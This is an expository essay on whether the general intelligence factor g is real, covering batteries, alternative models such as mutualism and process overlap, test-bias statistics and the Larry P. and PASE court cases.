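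Spearman's "indifference of the indicator" implies instead that test batteries made by different people from different tasks should yield the same general factor.

Researchers can test whether two batteries measure the same general factor by comparing correlations within each battery with correlations between them. Suppose each test in battery A has a loading of 0.8 on A's general factor, and each test in battery B has a loading of 0.7 on B's. If the two factors are the same, a test from A should correlate with a test from B at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the two factors correlate at only 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.28. In both cases, tests from A would correlate with each other at 0.64 and tests from B at 0.49, so correlations within each battery would not show whether the factors are the same.

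*Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) analysed the test scores of 436 adults aged 18 to 79 from a Minnesota study of twins who had grown up apart, including some of the twins' relatives and spouses. The participants took 42 tests from three batteries over about a week. One battery emphasised verbal knowledge and finding rules, another emphasised shapes and patterns, and the third was Wechsler's adult test, in which people mostly answer in their own words. The researchers identified broad factors within each battery, derived a general factor from each set, and estimated the correlations between the three general factors at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A model with a single general factor (g) for all three batteries fitted the data about equally well.

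Some of the tests measured g much better than others. Working out family relationships from a family tree had a loading of 0.85, and the three vocabulary tests had loadings of 0.81 or 0.82, but tracing a path through a grid of dots had a loading of only 0.31. Spearman's principle allows for this, because it concerns which factor the tests measure, and some tests can measure that factor badly.

Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard repeated the exercise with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen in *Still just 1 g* (2008). The batteries contained many tests of perception and dexterity and few of language, which made this a harder check. Nearly all the correlations between the batteries' general factors were at least 0.95. The exceptions involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, and the lowest was 0.77. That test has only four tasks, all similar pattern puzzles. So a battery apparently needs some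 variety before the exact choice of tests stops mattering, and a general factor drawn from one type of puzzle may partly reflect skill at that type of puzzle.

Results from children's tests are slightly less consistent. Keith and colleagues (2001), in *What Does the Cognitive Assessment System (CAS) Measure?*, gave the CAS and the Woodcock-Johnson to 155 pupils aged 8 to 11. The makers of the CAS rejected the usual idea of g and designed the battery to measure four mental processes (planning, attention, and two ways of handling information). Its general factor still correlated at 0.98 with that of the Woodcock-Johnson. Floyd and colleagues then compared the general factors of different batteries in five samples of between 83 and 200 children. They had predicted correlations above 0.95 in every sample but got 0.97, 0.95, 1.00, 0.89 and 0.92.

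The two lowest figures both involved the second edition of Alan Kaufman's children's test. They also came from the two smallest samples, and the researchers suspected that chance was partly responsible. The test might also measure a somewhat different g because the original edition, unlike the other batteries, came from theories about the brain, but these figures are weak evidence for that.

Floyd and colleagues also think that the near-perfect correlations for adults were too high. If two batteries both test memory, people with good memories will do well on both, whatever their g. If a statistical model does not let the two memory factors correlate with each other, this agreement may be counted as agreement in g. Floyd and colleagues let such factors correlate in their own models, and found lower correlations between the general factors. Johnson and colleagues had allowed some individual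 tests to correlate across batteries, and reported that relaxing other restrictions did not lower their correlations. The true correlation may be below 1.00, but even 0.89 is much higher than we should expect if each battery's general factor reflected only its maker's tastes.

This method also does not always find near-perfect agreement. Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues (2012) compared the general factor in mental tests (g) with the general factor in tests of reading, writing and mathematics, using samples of 2,520 and 4,969 young people. The correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, with a median of 0.80, so the method can distinguish g from a factor that closely resembles it.

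These figures describe factors inferred from whole groups. The IQ scores that individuals receive agree less well. In the samples that Floyd and colleagues used, IQ scores from different batteries correlated at 0.76 on average, and at only 0.82 after they corrected for unreliability. They attribute most of the remaining gap to batteries that give too much weight to some broad abilities and too little to others. With a correlation of 0.76, about a third of children would get scores at least 10 points apart on two batteries with the same average. The publisher's choice of subtests can still determine whether a child qualifies for a gifted programme that requires a score above 130.

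Close agreement on g between different test batteries would count against the claim that g is an accident of one publisher's choices. But it would not tell us what g is or why the tests correlate. Two broad batteries might agree because each samples many separate abilities, just as two polls of broad samples of voters will agree closely even though the voters don't all share a single opinion.

### Whether test makers built the correlations in

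Shalizi argues that tests correlate positively because psychologists design them to. In his first made-up table, one of the five tests fitted the general factor poorly. When he removed it, as a test maker might, the share of variation that the factor described rose from 56 to 68 per cent. He thinks test makers have done the same on a large scale. Like Gould, he complains that psychologists validate new tests against old ones, and he thinks they would never accept a test that did not correlate with Wechsler's, however much intelligence it required. The consistent correlations among accepted tests would then be unsurprising, because psychologists would have rejected the tests that did not correlate with the others.

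The blogger Dalliard replies in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* that many psychologists have tried to build tests without a general factor and none has succeeded. If the correlations came only from test makers' intentions, those who wanted tests of independent abilities should have been able to build them. Thurstone thought he had found seven independent abilities, but Spearman and the psychologist Hans Eysenck reanalysed his data in 1939 and found that the abilities correlated. The researchers who created the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson regarded g as a statistical artefact, yet all 29 of their tests correlated positively, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.73. The psychologist Robert Sternberg wrote tests of analytic, creative and practical intelligence, which he considered largely separate, but these also correlated highly.

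J. P. Guilford, who believed in as many as 160 separate abilities, came closest to finding an exception. He reported in 1964 that up to a quarter of the correlations among his tests were indistinguishable from zero. But he had mostly tested Californian university students, and selecting people for high ability tends to hide correlations. Height probably matters less among professional basketball players, who are all tall, than in a school team. When another researcher corrected Guilford's data for this and similar problems, every correlation was positive. Shalizi himself warns against drawing conclusions from people selected for high ability. When he kept only the imaginary people who scored above 120 on one of his made-up tests, its correlation with another fell from 0.24 to 0.02.

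The best example in Dalliard's list comes from outside intelligence testing. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget invented tasks to study how all children's thinking develops. He had little interest in ranking the children, and nobody chose his tasks because they correlated with an IQ test. In one kind, a child has to realise that water keeps its volume when poured into a taller glass. In 1985 Lloyd Humphreys and colleagues reported results for 27 such tasks from 150 children. The tasks had a strong general factor, with loadings from 0.32 to 0.80, and the children's results correlated highly with their scores on Wechsler's test. The sample included an unusually large number of children with mild intellectual disabilities, which would have raised the correlations.

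Dalliard has the better argument here. Test selection probably makes the general factor look tidier, but it does not explain why people who tried to avoid one kept finding it. Shalizi grants that almost any battery of mental tests will show positive correlations, which greatly weakens the charge that they come from design. He also predicted that different batteries would yield different general factors, which would agree only "by sheer luck". He is partly right about scores calculated by adding up subtests, where the correlations are about 0.76. But for factors inferred from whole batteries, the Minnesota and Dutch results are strong evidence against him. His more important argument, that positive correlations need not come from a single cause, does not depend on any of this.

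### What the batteries leave out

Agreement between batteries is less impressive if their makers all left out the same things. The three Minnesota batteries share no questions, but in all of them most tasks take a few minutes, the person works alone, and someone has decided in advance what counts as a good answer. None of them tests whether a person can plan a project over a month, settle a quarrel or notice that everyone else is working on the wrong problem. The Dutch batteries, which include tests of dexterity, and Piaget's tasks cover somewhat more than the usual range, but not these activities.

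Johnson and colleagues removed a test of aesthetic judgement because they considered it not directly relevant to cognitive ability. The Minnesota study had already skipped several others, including tests of originality, drawing and social perception, to save time and avoid duplication. These decisions probably made little difference to the results, since 42 tests remained. But Johnson and colleagues relied on a prior idea of cognitive ability, rather than on correlations, when they excluded aesthetic judgement.

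The American psychologist Howard Gardner defines intelligence much more broadly. In the 1980s he proposed that people have several intelligences, at first seven: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic (skill in using the body, as in dance or athletics), interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). Ordinary IQ tests cover the first three fairly well and the others barely or not at all. Dalliard dismisses bodily-kinaesthetic intelligence, arguing that it redefines "intelligence" to include skills with little intellectual content.

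This reply is reasonable for dancing. A chess player who cannot move her arms can play as well as ever by dictating her moves, but a dancer who only describes the steps has not danced. We can therefore distinguish mental from bodily skill without deciding which is more valuable, and Jensen's definition of the positive manifold excludes tasks that depend on motor skill or sharp senses. But this does not justify excluding the ability to understand other people, which is plainly mental. That ability is hard to test, partly because people disagree about the right answers, but this is no reason to say it isn't part of intelligence.

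Correlations cannot settle which tests count as tests of intelligence. If a test of understanding other people correlated strongly with vocabulary and puzzles, defenders of g could count it as another indicator of g. If it did not, they could say that it was not a test of intelligence, but then the claim that all tests of intelligence correlate would be true by definition. We also cannot count everything that does correlate as a measure of intelligence. Shalizi imagines a score that combines IQ, physical fitness and good looks. He expects all three to correlate positively and to predict success in life, so one could extract a general factor from them, but it would be silly to treat this factor as a real cause of anything.

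Suppose we add a fifth test, of understanding other people, to the four in Spearman's model, and its loading on g is only 0.2. It would correlate with the others at 0.18, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.12. The other four loadings and the factor itself would stay the same. But g would account for 46.8 per cent of the variation in the five tests, down from 57.5 per cent in the four, and adding more such tests would lower the figure further. Someone who counts such abilities as part of intelligence can accept every correlation that Spearman's defenders have found and still think that g is a small part of intelligence.

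## How the correlations could arise without a single ability

Different batteries yield nearly the same general factor, so something about the people who take them must produce the correlations, but a table of correlations does not show what that is. Vocabulary and arithmetic might correlate at 0.72 because one ability helps with both, because both tests require some of the same small skills, or because children who read well learn arithmetic faster. Psychologists have developed the last two ideas into mathematical models, and each can produce a general factor without a general ability.

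### Thomson's overlapping samples

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that Spearman's data did not require a general factor. Suppose the mind contains a very large number of small processes, and that being good at one does not make a person more likely to be good at another. Each test uses a random share of these processes, and a person's score is the sum of how well each of those processes works in that person.

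If one test uses a share p of the processes and another uses a share q, they will have about pqN processes in common. Let each process have a variance of 1. The average product of the two scores, measured from their means, is then pqN, because only the shared processes contribute to it. The standard deviations of the scores are √(pN) and √(qN), so:

correlation = pqN ÷ (√(pN) × √(qN)) = √(pq)

Suppose there are 10,000 processes, of which a vocabulary test uses 81 per cent and an arithmetic test 64 per cent. The two tests share about 5,184 processes, and their correlation is 5,184 ÷ (90 × 80), or 0.72. If pattern puzzles use 49 per cent and a memory test 36 per cent, all six correlations equal those that Spearman's model gave with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the three products in Spearman's check are also equal. A set of tests can therefore pass that check even if no single ability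 produces the correlations.

In 1916 Thomson demonstrated this with ten artificial tests. He made each test from between 20 and 1,500 factors, and no factor was common to all ten. The average discrepancy from Spearman's pattern was 0.016. In real data, chance errors would hide a discrepancy that small unless the researcher tested more than 1,000 people.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson's theory only restates Spearman's from a different starting point. He has a case mathematically, because in Thomson's model the correlation between a test and the total of all 10,000 processes is √p, which is 0.9 for vocabulary, the same as its loading in Spearman's model. That total accounts for the correlations just as g does. But it is only a total, so two people can have the same one while being good at largely different processes. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), which fits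 both models to data, concludes that they are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. Tredoux points out that Thomson did not claim to describe the mind's physical workings.

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, summarises more specific objections from Jensen and Eysenck. If overlap produces the correlations, similar tests should correlate most. Yet repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, while some tests that seem unrelated correlate highly. Some very narrow tests also have high loadings, although they presumably use few processes. And brain damage sometimes ruins one ability and spares the rest, which is hard to explain if every test uses a large random sample of the same processes. These are good objections to random sampling, but they are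 weaker against a theory that specifies which processes overlap.

### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, mutualism, named after the biological term for species that benefit each other. A child with a better short-term memory develops good learning strategies more easily, and those strategies make the memory more efficient. Language and reasoning may improve each other in the same way. Abilities that start out unrelated could therefore become correlated as children grow up.

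They borrowed their equation from models of animal populations. For ability i:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the ability's present level and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing. Kᵢ is the level at which it would stop growing without help, which depends mainly on biological limits, and aᵢ sets the pace. The first term describes growth that speeds up and then levels off. The second adds the help from every other ability j, where Mᵢⱼ is the strength of that help. Growth stops when dxᵢ/dt is zero, which gives:

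xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

If two abilities, memory and strategy, have M equal to 0.5 in both directions, a child with a limit of 10 for each will end up at 20 on both, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. A child with a limit of 13 for memory and 10 for strategy will end up at 24 on memory and 22 on strategy, so her better memory has also raised her strategy score. If the two limits vary equally and independently across children, the correlation between the final scores is 2M ÷ (1 + M²), or 0.8.

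Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, making all the limits independent and setting every M to 0.05. The abilities ended up correlating at about 0.5, and a single general factor fitted the data well. When they set every M to zero, the correlations disappeared. When they made the links stronger within four groups of abilities (0.08) than between them (0.02), they got four broad factors with a general factor above them, much like the modern hierarchy. The result also held with a few harmful links, such as time spent on chess leaving less time for other skills.

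In these simulations, people differ in overall performance, but the differences have no single cause. One person does well because of high limits for memory, another because of high limits for language, and a third because none of their limits is low.

The simulation shows only that mutualism could produce a general factor. The researchers chose the strengths of the 240 possible links between the sixteen abilities instead of measuring them. They reply that we already have good reason to believe some of the links exist, whereas g is "rather mysterious". That is a fair point, but only measurement could show whether the real links are strong enough to produce a general factor.

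### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, return to Thomson's idea, but instead of random sampling they propose that nearly all mental tests require executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. A verbal test also requires verbal processes, and a spatial test requires spatial ones. Because executive processes are involved in more tests than any others, they produce correlations between tests with quite different content.

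In their model, strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. To answer a verbal question, a person has to get through both its executive part and its verbal part, so the chance of a correct answer is the product of the two chances. Someone with a 90 per cent chance on the verbal part will get 90 per cent of the questions right if they always get through the executive part, but only 27 per cent if they get through it 30 per cent of the time. For someone with a 50 per cent chance on the verbal part, the figures are 50 and 15 per cent. Poor executive processes therefore reduce the gap between the two people's scores from 40 percentage points to 12.

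It follows that tests should correlate more strongly among low scorers. For example, half the people in a low-scoring group might get through the executive part 30 per cent of the time and the other half 60 per cent, while in a high-scoring group the figures might be 90 and 100 per cent. In both groups, half the people get through the verbal part 50 per cent of the time and the other half 90 per cent, the same is true of the spatial part, and all these differences are independent. On long tests, verbal and spatial scores would correlate at about 0.55 in the low-scoring group and 0.03 in the high-scoring one.

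Kovacs and Conway treat this pattern as well established and cite evidence for it going back to Spearman. Van der Maas and colleagues reviewed the same question and concluded that researchers had not replicated the pattern consistently. The pattern therefore gives the theory less support than Kovacs and Conway suggest.

Their evidence about lapses of attention is more striking. The psychologist John Duncan and colleagues had people watch two streams of letters and digits and read out the letters from one. Near the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign told them which side to watch from then on. Almost everyone with a fluid-reasoning score below 85 ignored the sign, while almost nobody above 100 did. The low scorers had understood the instruction and could repeat it afterwards, but failed to act on it at the right moment. Similarly, in tests of reaction time, people's slowest responses correlate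 with g almost twice as strongly as their fastest ones.

Tests of executive processes often correlate weakly with each other, so Kovacs and Conway think there are several such processes, and that different tests use different combinations of them. If there were only one, a defender of g could rightly say that they had just renamed g. How much the theory differs from Spearman's depends largely on how separate these processes turn out to be.

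### Causes and indexes

In Spearman's theory, differences in g cause people to differ on both vocabulary and puzzles. In the other theories, g is an index that summarises scores that have other causes. Psychologists call g a reflective variable in the first case, because the scores reflect it, and a formative variable in the second, because the scores form it.

Socioeconomic status is an index that researchers calculate from measures such as income, education and occupation, which correlate with each other. A large pay rise raises a woman's status, but her status did not cause the pay rise. To raise her status, she would have to change her income, education or job, since there is no separate quantity of status to adjust. Kovacs and Conway (2019) think g is like this, and conclude that an IQ score is an index of several specific abilities.

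Factor analysis can't show which kind of variable g is. Kovacs and Conway used their own theory to simulate test scores, with no single ability underlying the scores, and found that a model with g at the top of a hierarchy fitted the scores.

Whether g is a cause or an index affects whether intelligence tests can be neutral in definition. If g is a cause, researchers might discover it and then find out which tests detect it best, whatever anyone thinks of those tests. An index requires someone to decide what to include, as statisticians do for the cost of living. The close agreement between test batteries shows that the choice of tests affects g much less than the choice of components affects most indexes, at least within the usual range of mental tests. But if g is an index, there is no hidden quantity we could use to decide whether understanding other people belongs in it.

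### Differences between people and processes inside one person

Suppose John does well at both vocabulary and mental rotation. Kovacs and Conway warn against inferring that he uses the same ability for both tasks. The correlation between scores on the two tasks comes from comparing many people and does not describe what happens in John's head. They say that the last survivor of a meteor strike could still think but would have no g, because there would be nobody left to differ from. Jensen likewise held that a researcher could discover a mental process by observing one person but would need to observe several to discover a factor.

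Brain injuries give some evidence about what happens inside one person. Damage to one area of the brain can impair verbal ability and leave spatial ability intact, and damage elsewhere can do the reverse. Some developmental disorders have similarly uneven effects. These cases show that a large part of what each task requires is separate. Kovacs and Conway go further and argue that if John relied on one general ability for both vocabulary and rotation, an injury should not impair only one of them. But both tasks could need a general ability as well as a special one, and the injury might have damaged only the special one.

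### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Tests given to babies hardly predict adult intelligence. In a 1949 study, Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between test performance in the first three years of life and at 18. For tests taken in late childhood, the correlations with scores at 18 are between about 0.4 and 0.8. Mutualism fits this pattern, because early performance depends on how fast abilities start to grow, while adult performance depends on the limits to their growth and the links between them. However, when van der Maas and colleagues simulated a version of the g theory, with correlated limits and no links, they found the same rise in correlation with age. The lack of a strong general factor in infants therefore does not count against g, although finding one would count against mutualism.

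It would be more informative to follow people over time and see whether being good at one thing leads to faster growth in another. Ferrer and McArdle tested in 2004 whether fluid reasoning contributes to the growth of knowledge, and apparently found that it does not. Sarraf and colleagues consider this perhaps the most thorough test of the question. The result removes one of the more plausible links between abilities that mutualism could propose, though the model doesn't depend on any particular link.

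Training studies can't easily distinguish g from mutualism, because gains can spread under both. Training that raised g ought to improve every test in proportion to its loading. There is some evidence that practice on working memory (holding information in mind while using it) improves fluid reasoning, but mutualism also allows for this. In the simulation with 16 abilities, raising one ability's limit by 1 point would eventually raise that ability by 1.14 points and each of the others by 0.19. To tell this from a small rise in g, a study would need to measure gains on many untrained abilities quite precisely. Van der Maas and colleagues also warn that an ability can have a high loading because it helps many others or because many others help it. Gains from training it would spread widely only in the first case.

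Jensen suggested that the speed of the brain's electrical rhythms was the physical basis of g, but brain scans have not supported him. The condition of the brain's white matter, which carries signals between regions, is a better candidate, but it accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in g. Working memory correlates with fluid reasoning at 0.6 to 0.8, but with g as a whole at only 0.3 to 0.6. Correlations between very simple mental tasks and IQ scores rarely exceed 0.3, and Kovacs and Conway cite a review in which such tasks correlated with g but not with one another. That pattern suggests that g has several independent contributors. Van der Maas and colleagues say that the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g, and nobody has found one in the brain.

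The genetic evidence is more favourable to g. Twin studies put the heritability of test scores (the share of the variation that goes with genetic differences) between 0.5 and 0.8. That fits any of the theories, because different genes could affect different abilities. But Jensen also found that the tests with the highest loadings on g tended to be the most heritable, as we might expect if g is a biological cause. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this only by letting the genetic influences on different abilities correlate slightly, between 0.01 and 0.09. They admit that correlated limits go against the spirit of their model, but the correlations are far too small to produce the general factor without the links.

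In the latest proposal, Sarraf and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides are partly right, because the general factor is an index in knowledge tests and a cause in reasoning tests. They compared two networks of 12 measures each and found that the knowledge measures were more tightly connected. They then combined results from four large genetic studies. Knowledge tests showed stronger genetic influences that did not pass through the higher general factor, which fits an index built up from separate causes. They describe the evidence for a second general factor as weak. The tight connections among knowledge tests could also have a simpler explanation, such as good schooling, which improves vocabulary and general knowledge together. So far this is one team's interpretation, and other researchers would need to test it on new data.

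### The best case for a real g

Jensen thought of g as a property that affects many different processes, such as the speed at which they all run, so g could cause the correlations without being a single organ or process of intelligence. Similarly, computers with faster processors tend to be quicker at editing video, sorting files and playing chess, though these tasks use different programs. If one computer's video program stopped working, its processor speed would still affect the other tasks. This version of the theory can therefore fit the evidence from brain injuries, and it needs far fewer assumptions to explain the correlations than a theory with 240 separate links.

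Defenders of g can also point out that differences between people are stable. The Psychologist reports that about half of the variation in intelligence scores is stable from age 11 to about 80, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. A difference that lasts seven decades is unlikely to be an accident of the test. Fluid reasoning is also often statistically indistinguishable from g, so g may be closer to a recognisable ability than its critics allow.

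But an index can be stable too. In the mutualism model, adult scores stay the same as long as the limits on each ability and the links between abilities do. Similarly, people from rich families tend to remain better off than others for decades. The computer analogy would be much more convincing if someone had found the equivalent of processor speed, instead of a property of white matter that leaves 90 per cent of the variation in g unexplained. Some influences, such as good nutrition or genes that affect the whole brain, very probably do improve many abilities at once. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that a full explanation might combine a few especially important processes, overlap between tests, and abilities that help each other, in which case g would have general causes but would not itself be one of them.

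### What g is still good for

None of this affects the use of g for prediction. If scores at 11 correlate with exam results at 16, they do so whether g causes the scores or only summarises them, and van der Maas and colleagues have no objection to using it this way. More support is needed to claim that a high scorer has more of a single mental ability and that this ability explains the score. If Ana's g is just a summary of how well she does on many tests, it is circular to say that she does well on them because her g is high.

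In *g as bridge model*, the philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry (2021) thinks that g can do more than predict. On his account, people who call someone smart mean that the person is better than others at solving intellectual problems that the speakers consider worth solving. Cultures disagree about which problems those are, so g captures everyday intelligence imperfectly. It is also a poor description of the brain, because it leaves out the separate mechanisms and how they interact. But Curry argues that these omissions make g a good description of how the brain relates to everyday intelligence. It picks out the aspects of mental functioning that produce what many people in certain societies value as intelligence.

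Curry uses this to explain why g can predict success so well without measuring a single mental ability. Schools and employers reward people who can do what the school or employer wants done, rather than rewarding efficient mental processes for their own sake. A measure that combines the mental processes behind those achievements should therefore predict success better than a pure measure of one process, such as working memory.

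This explanation is plausible, but a biological cause that improved every ability would also make g predict success in most things people value. Curry's account would be easier to test if he specified in advance where g should predict success poorly. The obvious candidates are societies that prize abilities IQ tests leave out. If he is right, the predictive power of g depends partly on what a society rewards, even though the correlations between the tests are a matter of fact.

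## How tests are checked for bias between groups

On the WISC-R, the 1974 edition of Wechsler's test for children, white American children aged about six to ten averaged 103 and black children of the same age averaged 88. American psychologists had known of gaps of about this size since around the First World War. A test is biased against a group if members of that group score lower than other people who have the same amount of whatever the test is supposed to measure. A gap in averages does not show this, because an accurate test will also give two groups different averages if they really differ in what it measures.

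Even an unbiased test would not show whether a difference between groups is inborn. Accurate scales will show that children in a famine weigh less than children elsewhere, but the cause is a lack of food. Similarly, even if an IQ test measures the reasoning of black and white children equally well, the gap in their scores might come from poverty, worse schools or anything else that affects how reasoning develops.

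### Comparing people with the same total score

Suppose 400 people from each of two groups take a test. In group A, 300 people get a high total score and 100 a low one; in group B, 100 get a high score and 300 a low one. In both groups, 80 per cent of high scorers and 40 per cent of low scorers answer a particular question correctly. Overall, 70 per cent of group A answer it correctly, compared with 50 per cent of group B. But once we know someone's total score, knowing their group doesn't help us predict whether they will answer correctly.

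Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call the overall difference in pass rates "impact" and distinguish it from differential item functioning (DIF). *A DIF Primer* (2003), from the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service, defines DIF as a difference in how people from different groups do on a question when their knowledge and skill are about equal. The question in the example has impact but no DIF.

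To check a question, an analyst sorts people into bands by total score and compares the two groups within each band. Suppose that in one band, 60 people from group A get the question right and 40 get it wrong, while in group B 45 get it right and 55 get it wrong. The odds of a right answer are 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, in group A and 45 ÷ 55, or about 0.82, in group B. Dividing 1.5 by 0.82 gives an odds ratio of about 1.83. If the question worked the same way in both groups, the ratio would be about 1.

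The analyst then combines the bands using the Mantel-Haenszel method. For each band, the analyst multiplies A's right answers by B's wrong answers, and A's wrong answers by B's right answers, then divides each product by the number of people in the band. Here that gives 60 × 55 ÷ 200 = 16.5 and 40 × 45 ÷ 200 = 9. If the next band has 80 right and 20 wrong in group A, and 70 right and 30 wrong in group B, its figures are 12 and 7. The combined odds ratio is (16.5 + 12) ÷ (9 + 7), or 1.78.

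ETS puts the result on what it calls the delta scale by multiplying the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35. An odds ratio of 1.83 becomes about −1.42. Zero means no difference, and a negative number means that the question is harder for group B than for people in group A with the same total scores. ETS then sorts questions into three categories, whose limits *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!* sets out:

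| Category | Size on the delta scale, ignoring the sign | Statistical condition |
|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 1 | Also includes larger differences that chance could easily explain |
| B, slight to moderate | At least 1 (an odds ratio of 1.53) | Reliably different from 0 |
| C, moderate to large | At least 1.5 (an odds ratio of 1.89) | Reliably greater than 1 |

If the analyst had only the first band, the question would be in category B, though with 200 people it would barely meet the statistical condition. These limits are conventions, and stricter ones would remove more unfair questions but also more good ones. In *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, Zwick (2012) examined how strict the rules should be and how many test takers they require. She also considered refinement, in which the analyst removes suspect questions from the total score and matches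 people again, so that unfair questions don't affect the matching.

A large difference does not prove that a question is unfair. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls differential item functioning necessary but not sufficient for bias. Suppose girls do worse on the geometry questions in a mathematics test than boys with the same total score. If geometry is part of mathematics, the questions may be measuring a real difference in a skill that belongs in the test. But if a question about area can be understood only by someone who knows the layout of a baseball field, it partly measures knowledge of baseball. The statistics identify which questions to examine, but the test maker has to decide what the test ought to cover to tell a fair difference from an unfair one.

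### Measurement invariance

Psychologists can apply a similar check to whole subtests. They assume that a person's score depends on an underlying ability:

score = t + b × ability + e

Here ability is in standard deviations above or below the average of a reference group. The number t is the score we would expect from someone of average ability, b is how many points each standard deviation of ability adds, and e is everything else, including luck. Measurement invariance requires these numbers to be the same in every group. It comes in levels, each of which adds a condition to the one before:

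| Level | What must be the same in each group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which subtests measure which abilities | The general pattern of abilities |
| Metric | Also b, for every subtest | How strongly the ability goes with other things, such as grades |
| Scalar | Also t, for every subtest | The groups' average ability |
| Strict | Also how much e varies | Individual scores, which are then equally precise in each group |

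Suppose that on a vocabulary subtest t is 50 and b is 8 in group A, while t is 45 and b is 8 in group B. The subtest then has metric but not scalar invariance. Researchers could still study whether children with better vocabularies get better grades in each group. But a child in group B would score five points lower than an equally able child in group A, so comparing the groups' averages would be a mistake. If instead t were 50 in both groups but b were 8 in one and 5 in the other, metric invariance would also fail, and the size of the unfairness would depend on the child's ability.

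Researchers fit a model to both groups' scores, force these numbers to be equal across the groups, and see how much worse the model fits. If only one or two subtests cause the worse fit, researchers can let the numbers for those subtests differ and compare the groups on the rest. Comparisons between countries or generations have to meet the same conditions.

### A disadvantage shared by every question

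All these methods use the test to check itself. In a widely used model of test answers, the logarithm of a person's odds of getting a question right is their ability minus the question's difficulty. Suppose that every question is 0.6 units harder for group B, about as much as the question in the earlier example. Then, for anyone in group B:

ability − (difficulty + 0.6) = (ability − 0.6) − difficulty

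An unfair test can give someone the same chance of a right answer on every question as a fair test would give someone less able, so nobody can tell the two cases apart by analysing the answers.

Matching on the total score fails for the same reason. A child in group B who would have got 30 questions right on a fair test might get 25 right on this one. The analyst then compares her with children in group A who also got 25 right but are less able than she is. They do about as well as she does on each question, so the analyst finds no sign of bias.

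The problem can arise even when only some questions are unfair. If 20 out of 40 questions are 0.6 units harder for group B, the total score absorbs about half of that disadvantage, so the unfair questions seem about 0.3 units harder for group B and the fair ones about 0.3 units easier. On the delta scale, each of these differences is 0.7, which is small enough to put all 40 questions in category A.

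Checks for measurement invariance can miss bias in a similar way, but they miss fewer kinds. The bias would have to lower the score on each subtest in proportion to b. Defenders can fairly reply that most cultural biases wouldn't do this. Unfamiliar words, for example, should affect a vocabulary subtest much more than a test of repeating digits. But distrust of the examiner or inexperience with tests might lower performance on all the demanding subtests in roughly this way. Poor schooling might do so too, but if it has weakened a child's reasoning, a low score accurately measures the result.

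### Two judges and the same tests

In two American court cases, judges considered the test questions themselves as part of deciding whether IQ tests were biased. In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), a federal case in California, black children challenged the state's use of IQ tests to place pupils in separate classes for the "educable mentally retarded". Black children were 10 per cent of California's pupils but about 25 per cent of those in these classes. The state's rules had set a maximum score of about 70 for placement. Roughly 2 per cent of all children scored that low, compared with about 15 per cent of black children.

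Judge Robert Peckham ruled that the tests were biased. Much of his evidence was indirect. Publishers had developed the tests on white children, and Wechsler had warned in 1944 that his norms did not apply to black Americans. When publishers later added black children to their samples, they kept most of the questions. In a study of 4,000 children, the gap between black and white children was about 12 IQ points in vocabulary but only 2 in a coding task. Peckham took this as a sign that language was part of the problem.

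The question Peckham discussed most was what a child should do if a much smaller child starts a fight. A child who said "hit back" got no credit. Black children aged six and seven missed this question more than twice as often as white children, and he thought only culture could explain the difference. But this figure shows impact. Black children had lower average scores on the test as a whole, so we would expect them to miss this question more often even if it was fair.

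Nine months later, in *Parents in Action on Special Ed. (PASE) v. Hannon* (1980), Judge John Grady of the federal district court in northern Illinois heard several of the same witnesses and reached the opposite conclusion. He doubted that any of the dozen or so lawyers had read the tests properly, so he went through the questions himself. He found eight suspect questions in two editions of Wechsler's children's test, including ones that asked about the colour of rubies, the meaning of C.O.D. (cash on delivery) and what a stomach does. A witness said many black children answered that a stomach growls. He found one suspect question in the Stanford-Binet, which asked which of two people was prettier, much like Binet's old question about faces. He thought so few questions would almost never change which class a child was placed in.

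The two girls who brought the Chicago case had spent years in the wrong classes. They had normal intelligence, but learning disabilities made it hard for them to tell some shapes and sounds apart. A psychologist who testified for them said that the uneven pattern of their subtest scores should have revealed this. An IQ score can therefore be badly misleading about an individual even if the test has no cultural bias.

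Grady's best argument was about the questions that nobody had criticised. On average, black children did worse on every question, including mazes and coding tasks that few children of any race had met before. If culture explained the whole gap, all 328 questions on the WISC-R would have to be biased, and he could not believe that the test makers had biased every question by accident. They had removed some questions on which boys and girls differed, but removing every question with a racial gap would have left no test. This is a good argument against blaming the gap on unfamiliar words and facts, but it is much weaker against a disadvantage that affects every question at once, which the statistical checks could also miss.

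Grady noted that nobody had studied in detail how black and white children did on all the questions. Koh, Abbatiello and McLaughlin (1984), in *Cultural Bias in WISC Subtest Items*, then checked seven of his suspect questions in the records of 360 Chicago children, half black and half white, all with IQ scores between 55 and 85. The two groups' average scores were within about a point of each other, so the study roughly compared children with equal totals. It found no statistically significant difference between the races on any of the seven questions. On the fight question, 71 per cent of white children and 73 per cent of black children got credit. A witness had said that black children might take "ruby" for a girl's name, but none of those in the study did.

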